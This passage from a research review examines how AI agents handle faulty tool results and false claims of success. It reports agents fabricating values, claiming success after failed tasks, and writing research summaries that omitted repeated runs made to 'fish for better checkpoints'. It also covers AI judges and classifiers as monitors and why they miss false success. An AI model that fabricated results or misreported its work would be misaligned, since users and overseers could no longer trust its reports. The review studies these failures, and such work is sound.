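An agent's final answer shows whether bad data got through, but not whether the agent noticed it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured the two separately, using 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. This public test of tool use has simulated environments that include file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings.

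Kraishan tested six models in 1,920 trials. A fifth of the trials had no fault. The rest were set up so that one tool call would time out, name a tool that had disappeared, use a parameter that the tool no longer accepted, or return a corrupted value. The first three faults produce an explicit error. The corrupted value has the right type and format but the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. After a fault fired, later calls worked normally. Kraishan excluded trials in which the planned fault never fired, leaving 1,694 for analysis.

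A judge model then read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without being told whether there had been a fault. It labeled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its labels matched a human coder's in 85.9% of a sample of 92 trials.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

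The last row shows that agents also reported a problem in about a quarter of the cases where nothing was wrong, so some of their complaints about corrupted values must be coincidental. The 58.8% in the row above therefore overstates how often agents notice corrupted values.

If agents notice a share *d* of corrupted values and complain about the rest at the usual rate of 26.8%, then 0.588 = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.268. By this rough correction, agents notice about 44% of corrupted values, compared with 88% of explicit errors.

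The three explicit errors require different responses: trying again, finding another tool, or rewriting the request. Yet agents noticed all three at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%. Kraishan infers that agents react to the error message and give much less attention to the content of a result. To notice a corrupted value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, such as by checking a fuel reading against the size of the tank.

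### How much damage did the faults do?

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the environment ended in exactly the state that the same model had reached on the same task without a fault. This avoids blaming the fault when the model could not have done the task anyway. But a model can take a different path each time, and two runs without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Recovery rates should therefore be compared with 63.3% rather than 100%.

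Compared with the baseline from repeated clean runs, only the missing tool clearly did harm, with agents recovering in 39.9% of trials. Recovery rates for timeouts (59.6%), renamed parameters (59.2%) and corrupted values (60.4%) were all close to the baseline. Without the repeated clean runs, all four faults would have looked damaging.

Kraishan's measure covers the state of the environment but not what the agent tells the user, so the figure for corrupted values is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent when a replacement kettle will arrive, and the delivery service returns the wrong date. The agent passes the date on, and the customer waits at home on the wrong day. The trial would still count as recovered because every database is correct.

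*Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports a similar gap with faults copied from production incidents. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the episodes where the researchers could track them. About two thirds of those episodes still passed the task's check.

Noticing a fault did not guarantee recovery either. In Kraishan's trials, agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% where they didn't. This comparison mixes different kinds of fault, and corrupted values are hard to notice but easy to recover from by this measure. Among trials with the same kind of fault, noticing was associated with better recovery, but the link was too weak to be statistically reliable after further adjusting for the model.

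### Do stronger models do better?

Both experiments used models well behind the strongest available in December 2026. Kaynar and colleagues tested the two Llama models from 2024, DeepSeek-V4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Kraishan also tested Haiku 4.5, along with older DeepSeek and Qwen models. Two other studies used more capable models, but these are also at least a generation behind the best.

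In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and simulated tools. With working tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks. When one tool returned an explicit error on the first call, it completed 49.0%. When that first call returned wrong data instead, it completed 5.75%. A simple retry would have worked in both cases. The researchers had designed the wrong data to be detectable by common sense, with errors such as negative prices and a total of ten items next to a list of two.

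Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success with working tools, but only about 5 points in recovery from faults. The exact ratio means little because the sample is small and the models differ in more than size. Still, the result suggests that recovery will improve more slowly than general ability.

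*RITE* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, on tasks from real e-commerce systems. Each agent took over a half-finished job. The versions of a job's history differed at only one point, which held a correct value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit error.

The models succeeded in 72% to 83% of runs when given the correct value, 51% to 56% when given an explicit error, and 28% to 40% when given a wrong value. The judge model rejected many answers that human reviewers accepted, so the true success rates are probably higher. The same judge graded all three conditions, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

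The agents noticed the wrong value and acted on it in 21% to 34% of runs, with Claude Opus 4.8 doing best. These rates are lower than Kraishan's 58.8% partly because an agent had to respond to the problem, for example by calling the tool again, as well as identify it.

A wrong value can misdirect a whole task. In one case, the researchers changed the category of an article in a user's reading history from "stocks" to "cats". The agent, running on GLM-5.2, then looked at the user's videos and found nothing about finance or pets. It still treated the absence of finance videos as confirmation of the "cats" category and recommended cat food and litter.

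In this benchmark, calling the original tool again would normally have returned the correct value, but agents did so in fewer than one in ten runs with a wrong value. About a third of the agents that noticed the problem and called the tool again still failed the task. Some got the right data and then replaced it with their own assumption.

Opus 4.8 kept 53% of its normal success rate when it received a wrong value, compared with an average of 39% for the open-weight models. Stronger models therefore seem to handle wrong values somewhat better, but the best model tested still lost almost half of its successes. None of these studies shows how the newest models would do.

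### Does reasoning help?

Language models often write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which seems likely to help them catch bad data. Kaynar and colleagues tested this by rerunning their experiment with agents that acted without writing out their reasoning. The share of correct answers stayed about the same, but the agents admitted failure less often and fabricated more. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with truncated data.

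Kraishan's results seem to point the other way. The six models formed three pairs, each with a *reasoning model*, which deliberates before it answers, and an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. The gap was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and only the Qwen result held up in every analysis. Recovery was about the same in both groups.

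The two findings are compatible if some reasoning helps and additional reasoning doesn't. Kaynar and colleagues compared agents that wrote down their reasoning with agents that wrote none. Kraishan compared models with and without extra deliberation, but even those without it were told to work step by step and could comment on a result before their next call.

The way Kraishan measured noticing may also explain part of the gap. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so an agent that spotted a problem and worked around it without saying so counted as not having noticed. Reasoning models may resolve their doubts while deliberating and then mention them less. They did change their next action 10.4 points more often, which could mean they were reacting to faults they didn't report. However, any new call counted as a change, so an agent that accepted a wrong value and continued with its original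 plan would have scored the same way.

More reasoning can do harm in a related situation, where the agent has no suitable tool or only irrelevant ones. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning hallucinated about tools more often in such tasks, and that switching on the thinking mode of Qwen3 models also increased these hallucinations. The agent has no faulty result to inspect in those tasks, so extra thought may go into finding a way to continue. A fairer test of the disagreement would switch deliberation on and off in the same model and grade the final answers as well as the comments.

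### Does it help to tell agents to check?

The simplest remedy is to warn the model in the prompt that a tool may be wrong. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested this with arithmetic problems and a broken calculator, which might return 205 or −25 instead of 25. Without a warning, the models often copied the wrong number, even for problems they could solve without a calculator. When the prompt included a warning and a request to verify the output, and the models also reasoned step by step, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81%. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 86% to 89%.

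Later results with agents are mixed. Kraishan added a line asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. It made no measurable difference. The models noticed corrupted values 60.6% of the time without the line and 59.6% with it.

Zhu and colleagues saw large gains from a longer prompt. In it, they warned agents that tools might return unexpected data, and told them to consider whether values were reasonable and to stop and report if a step was impossible. When a tool's first reply contained wrong data, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 5.75% to 27.75%. Both rates remained far below those with working tools.

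Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the agents could check a result against. In the calculator test, the model had only one result to judge and could work out the answer itself. Sun and colleagues found that models caught errors more easily in problems they could already solve. In ToolMaze, the faulty data often contradicted itself or common sense. Kraishan's agents had to find less obvious errors in the middle of a longer job, with only a general instruction to guide them.

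The experiment by Kaynar and colleagues fits this explanation. They told agents to report unavailable data and never make up values. Fabrication after permission errors fell from 15% to 6%, but with truncated data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't know its data are incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

Prompts can also make agents more suspicious without making them more successful. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but their success improved much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't improve at all. In the calculator study, warnings led the smaller models to reject many correct results as well.

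A reminder to check results would probably do little to help the refund agent, because the "40" in the confirmation matches the $40 it meant to pay. The agent would need a source that shows the unit, such as the payment record.

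## How often do agents report success after failing, and who notices?

Experiments with broken tools show how agents react to faults that researchers planted, but not how often agents claim success after an ordinary failure. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani counted such false successes in two public collections of agent runs, one from customer service and one from tasks in personal apps.

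### False success in customer service

The customer-service runs come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a company's records. After each run, software compares the final state of the environment with the state the task requires. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs.

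Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. "Your refund has been processed" counted as false success, while "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human counted as honest failure. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A person labeled 200 of the unambiguous failures and agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of them.

| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
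|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. Among all conversations, false success occurred in about one in ten for airline and retail, but in only 15 of 4,050 for telecom.

The phrase search can't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that made the wrong change and described it accurately. Suppose a customer is owed $40, and the agent refunds $30 and reports a $30 refund. The report counts as false success because it presents the task as done, but the customer can at least see the wrong amount in the message.

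False success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found mostly explanations of why the requested action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had. These percentages are shares of each model's failures, so a model that rarely fails can have a high percentage and still mislead few customers.

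### How much is a claim of success worth?

The second collection comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. The runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier.

Advani left out two agent designs that never wrote "fail" and all runs that stopped without writing anything. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success".

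That share looks much worse than the one for customer service, partly because of the exclusions. The two remaining designs also produced 1,042 runs that stopped without a status. If those count as failures too, the share of false success falls to about 49%.

Someone who receives a report of success needs a different number, the share of such reports that are false. The published counts allow a rough calculation. In AppWorld, the two designs reported success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false. In tau2-bench, the share is about 7% if every successful run ended with a claim of success, and higher if some did not. The older models failed far more of their tasks, so their claims of success were much less reliable.

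False success also made up a larger share of failures on easier tasks, accounting for 88% at AppWorld's lowest difficulty level and 70% at the highest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that reported failure, which suggests that many of the former stopped too early.

### When the customer can check

In tau2-bench's airline and retail settings, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom setting, which includes tasks such as fixing a device, the simulated customer can also act and check the result. If the agent wrongly says that a phone works again, the customer may correct it immediately. The customer in the refund example can't immediately check the agent's claim, because they can't see the payment record and the money takes days to arrive.

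This is a plausible reason for the low rate in telecom, but the data don't establish it. Telecom is the study's only setting of its kind, and it differs from the others in its tasks as well as in what the customer can do. Troubleshooting may end in a handover more often than a refund request does.

The phrase search may also have worked less well in telecom. Its list includes refunds, bookings and orders but nothing specific to phones, so a message like "your data connection works again" would count as ambiguous. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the share in the other settings. A better test would run the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the result and once with one who can't.

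### What is known about newer models

The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than any in these collections. Developers publish some evidence about them in *system cards*, the reports released with new models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for engineers, cites Anthropic's June 2026 card as showing that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

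That is a large improvement, but it comes from one evaluation of one kind of summary, so it isn't a rate of false success in everyday work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the same card, describes problems in 886 real sessions from Anthropic's internal use. Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same generation, skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, which applies to all such evaluations.

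*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a guide to reviewing the records of coding agents, describes three kinds of false report. The agent may say that something works when it could not verify this, leave out errors that appeared in the tool output, or claim to have done work it never did.

A report can also mislead even when each of its statements is accurate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for training language models, giving each agent 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

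The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both agents also described their new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect and drew on existing work.

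Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but omitted what a reader most needed to know. They leave open whether the agents cheated on purpose or were confused. A monitor that checked each statement against the logs could have passed both reports. The researchers found the problem by going through the work behind the claims. Doing so takes expertise and removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

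A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also tended to overrate novelty. Evaluators of a biology exercise found it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", according to Anthropic's November system card (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

### Why AI judges missed false success

Many developers monitor agents with an *AI judge*, a language model that reads the record of a run and assesses whether the agent completed its task. Advani tested five judges on a sample of the customer-service runs. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for current models. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a suspicion score.

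The performance measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The highest score any judge reached with any prompt was 0.64, by Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.58. Telling judges to verify a checklist or to go through the conversation turn by turn made little difference. When Advani gave some judges the official task description, including the actions a successful agent would take, the best of them scored 0.63.

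The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's account of its own work, and judges of this kind are good at catching failures the agent admits. Three of the judges rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted the problem.

Removing the closing message didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the rest of the run's record often looks normal too when an agent falsely reports success. In the refund example, a judge that reads only that record has no more reason to doubt the result than the agent did.

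Advani also reports that the judges reached at most 0.54 on the AppWorld runs, but that score is a poor measure of their ability. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the sample contained only 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, so the correct answer was always "no". A perfect judge would have been equally suspicious of all 200 runs and scored 0.5. The judges also saw only the sequence of calls, and sometimes the task, but not what the calls returned. The case against AI judges therefore depends on the customer-service data.

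### Why simple classifiers did better

Advani also trained text classifiers to separate false successes from real ones. These classifiers count single words and pairs of words, give more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and learn which ones tend to accompany a false success. On customer-service tasks outside the training data, two of them reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.83. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better, at 0.83. A word-based classifier took about a millisecond per run, while a judge took about four seconds.

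The classifiers probably did better mainly because they were trained on thousands of runs with known outcomes from the same benchmark, whereas the judges were given no examples. The result is useful to a company that has such data, but it doesn't show that counting words is a better way to assess a conversation than reading it.

The way Advani defined false success may have helped the classifiers too. Every false success in the data contains a phrase that claims completion and none that admits failure, while a real success can end in any words, so a classifier can score better by recognizing these phrases. To test for this, Advani trained a classifier on everything except the closing message, and its AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. But that test seems to have allowed the same tasks in both the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

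In practice, a company would have staff review the most suspicious runs. If they reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. Advani's corresponding figure for the best judge is 13%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the published results imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still scores higher, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

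A classifier on AppWorld scored even higher, at 0.95, but that result has little value for monitoring. Its reported test sets add up to exactly the 1,879 failed runs, so it apparently distinguished false successes from failures the agents reported, which the agents' own status field already does. A monitor has to identify which runs marked "success" really succeeded.

### Do the classifiers work in a new domain?

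Distribution shift can degrade a monitor trained on old runs, just as it can degrade the agent. When Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. The classifiers had learned words specific to each business, and removing names and other identifiers didn't help.

Some examples from the new domain restored most of the performance, at least for the simplest classifier:

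| Labeled examples of each kind from the new domain | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.83 |

A tree-based classifier got worse with the same examples and performed close to chance, probably because it overfitted the small sample.

Finding 100 false successes takes a lot of checking because they are rare. If they occur in one conversation out of ten, a company has to check the outcomes of about 1,000 conversations. It would also need to repeat some of that work when its products or rules change.

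A change of model seems to matter less if the tasks stay the same. Classifiers not trained on a particular model's runs still averaged an AUROC of about 0.9 on them. However, classifiers trained on an earlier version of the benchmark, with models from 2024, reached only 0.73 on the newer runs. Trained classifiers are therefore less dependable in unfamiliar conditions, when companies have more need for a warning.

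### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can run an agent's code, which is a more direct check than an AI judge, but tests detect only the problems they were written to look for. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent systems on 150 tasks that required writing secure code or repairing code with known security flaws. They obtained 1,030 valid results.

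The researchers first checked that each result was valid code and passed the available functional tests. They then used security tools to look for weaknesses in the code that passed. The tools flagged 252 results, and a manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures.

In one task, an agent had to fix a program that passed outside input to the computer's command line, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless input, so the program passed.

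In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, as it did here. In 36 cases, it added a protection that was incomplete or easy to bypass. In the other 52, it created a weakness that the original code didn't have, for example by writing a password or secret key directly into the program. The incomplete protections had the highest average risk score, and they can also mislead a human reviewer, who sees a defense and assumes the problem is solved.

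Four of the seven systems divided the work among several agents, and most of their runs included a reviewer agent. In one case, a planning agent left out the requirement that users could open files only in a permitted folder. The programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking that all the requested functions were there. In the cases that Bai and colleagues confirmed, reviewers rarely flagged the weakness. Those cases would exclude runs in which a reviewer got the weakness fixed, so we can't tell from the study what share of weaknesses reviewers catch.

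The 17% failure rate (170 of 1,030 results) can't be generalized, because the researchers chose many of the later tasks to find more examples of particular weaknesses, and every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The security tools may also have missed some weaknesses, which the manual review would not have caught.

### Eight weeks in one deployed system

Benchmarks specify a correct final state, so researchers can find every failure that the benchmark defines. In ordinary use, someone has to notice the failure. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in the personal-assistant agent that once reported an invented crisis at Hugging Face. In each one, the system failed while all its automated indicators showed that it was healthy. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

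The 13-hour incident began when an agent finished handling an alert and saved a completion note in a file it called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software reserves that filename. When the file contains any text, the software prompts the model to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention, and another component removes the code word before messages go out.

For the next 13 hours, the model answered every user message with the code word, and the user received nothing. No component reported an error because each was working as designed. Wu later changed the software so the agent could no longer write to the file.

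In the 60-day incident, a backup to an external drive was failing. The operating system had denied the scheduled job access, and it did the same to the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log. The empty output misled the investigation much as empty results mislead agents in fault-injection experiments.

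Wu estimates that a person reading the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures, typically by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. The system's software tests, which numbered 4,286 by the end of the study, caught almost none of them. This is partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a problem that a test caught in time never became a silent failure.

The 70% is a rough estimate, and it probably depends on the reader. Wu built the system, used it every day and set aside half an hour a week to look for problems in its output. A customer who gets a polite message about a refund has neither the knowledge nor the motive to check it that closely. Even an expert notices a missing digest more easily than a wrong number in one that arrives on time.

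Wu also had a language model review the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but because it saw only a sample of the text, it once reported that a complete message had been cut off.

For months, 67 of the system's automated checks passed every time without testing anything, because the software looked for their instructions in the wrong place and ran an empty piece of code instead. The system had 827 checks by the end of the study. Wu discovered the problem after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which didn't flag the violation.

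Partway through the study, Wu reviewed 15 incidents and concluded that the checks would have fully prevented none and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem. Wu judged that the checks added after each incident would at least half block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases (87%), based on how well they fit known failures rather than on a count of repeats they stopped.

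All these figures come from one system with one human operator, and no independent coders checked Wu's classification. The list also includes only failures that someone eventually found, so it omits any that were still silent when the study ended, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

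## Why do models guess instead of admitting failure, and can training change it?

Models may invent answers and falsely claim success because developers train and select them with tests that give no credit for admitting failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for factual questions, and part of it also applies to agents.

### Why guessing pays

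Language models are first trained to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this training leads to errors even if the text contains none, because many facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model with only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This explains why a model doesn't know some birthdays, but not why it makes up a date instead of saying "I don't know".

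Kalai and colleagues attribute that to how tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed use this grading. Developers choose data, methods and models by such scores, which favor a model that guesses over an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain summary of the work, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

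The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and the model has probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

Suppose the refund agent suspects the payment service has switched to cents, but still thinks dollars are 60% likely. Without a penalty, sending the request in dollars scores 0.6 points on average, and handing the case to staff scores 0. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong request, sending it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the agent should hand the case over. If the agent were 80% sure, sending the request would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should send it.

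*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature* in 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last two columns show their scores in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
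| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. It probably didn't know more, because when both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

### What an agent's grader sees

Many agent benchmarks check only the final state of the environment. If the task is to refund $40, an agent that refunds 40 cents gets no points, and neither does one that hands the case over because it is unsure whether the amount is in dollars or cents. The programming benchmark SWE-bench tests the agent's code, and its score likewise doesn't distinguish a wrong fix from an admission of uncertainty. Such grading gives agents a reason to attempt every task. But once an attempt has failed, a false claim of success earns no more than an honest report, because neither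 affects the score.

A confident closing message gets a higher reward when the grader relies on it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes the extreme case in a simple economic model. If nobody verifies the outcome and a claim of success brings any extra reward, the agent always does best by claiming success.

Most real graders catch some false claims. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a claim of success that it accepts, 0 for an honest report of failure, and −*L* for a false claim that it catches. If it catches a share *c* of false claims, lying scores (1 − *c*) − *cL* on average. With no penalty, lying scores higher than admitting failure unless the grader catches every lie, but with a penalty of 3, catching a quarter of lies is enough to remove that advantage.

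Graders that can't check the outcome may also favor confidence itself. The AI judges in Advani's study rated failed runs as more complete when the agent ended confidently, so training agents on those ratings would reward confident endings. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings inherit the preference.

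The effect of a reward that ignores the report is less obvious. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to reach a target. The models had already learned to report failed attempts, and the new training rewarded only correct solutions.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times, varying only the random seed. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They presented a wrong answer as correct in 9% to 28% of their failures. Even a change in how the hardware grouped its calculations, which affects only rounding, could move the share of failures admitted between 19% and 85%.

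On average, admissions fell only slightly, from 68% of failures before training to 63% after, and half of the runs ended above the starting rate. Rewarding correct solutions therefore didn't consistently teach these models to hide failures, but how honest they became depended largely on chance. Training did discourage honesty somewhat, because admissions appear only in failed attempts, and training made the whole text of a failed attempt less likely, including the admission. When Feng and colleagues shielded the admission from this effect in three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by 19 percentage points on average. But shielding didn't reliably make the runs more alike, so this effect doesn't explain the variation between them.

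The results for larger models are less clear. In eight runs with a 32-billion-parameter model that learned about reporting only from its prompt, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 6% to 63% by a conservative count, but the success rate on the puzzles also varied widely, from 30% to 62%.

Other rewards may encourage bluffing more strongly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check before training whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule that avoids this. Its experiments also used small models, tested on a synthetic task, code and grade-school mathematics.

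### Can a model judge its own chances?

The penalty formula assumes that the model's estimate of *p* is accurate. A model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right half the time will lose points even if it follows the rule.

The experiment in *Nature* tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the SimpleQA questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models responded to the rule by abstaining more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

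Even a crude estimate of confidence helped. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. Under ordinary grading, the same method lowered the accuracy of all four models, including Gemini's from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected it.

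Developers can also train models to estimate their confidence. In *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, Ni, Bi and colleagues first teach a model to express how consistent its own answers are, which requires no answer key, and then correct these estimates with a small number of graded answers. But consistency is a poor guide when every attempt starts from the same wrong information. For example, the refund agent would read "refund of 40 succeeded" as $40 each time.

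Choosing *t* is also difficult. Users rarely state how much harm a mistake would do, and the harm varies from case to case. A refund agent that is unsure of the unit might underpay a customer by $39.60 or overpay by thousands, and a single threshold can't suit both. The *Nature* article accepts that tests without stated rules resemble real use more closely, and that a model should ideally judge the severity of a mistake from the context.

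### How often do current models guess?

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis already penalizes wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When the firm launched the first version, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

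Artificial Analysis calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by dividing its wrong answers by all its responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

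These rates are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its rate is 10/20, or 50%. Another gets 30 right and 7 wrong and declines 63, so its rate is 7/70, or 10%. The first model's rate is five times as high, but it gives only three more wrong answers per 100 questions, and 50 more right ones.

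At maximum effort, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, the model got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%, because it would give no wrong answers.

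The rate also doesn't measure how often a model answers despite being uncertain. A wrong answer may come from something false that the model learned and gives with high confidence, and a lucky guess counts as correct.

Still, the rate can fall sharply without much gain in knowledge. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra later had a rate of 59%, but this isn't necessarily a step back, because Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions by then.

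According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the firm's main index and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. Even the smaller weight on hallucinations discourages many guesses. If a model has 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, another guess raises its expected score only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

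### Rewarding a separate confession

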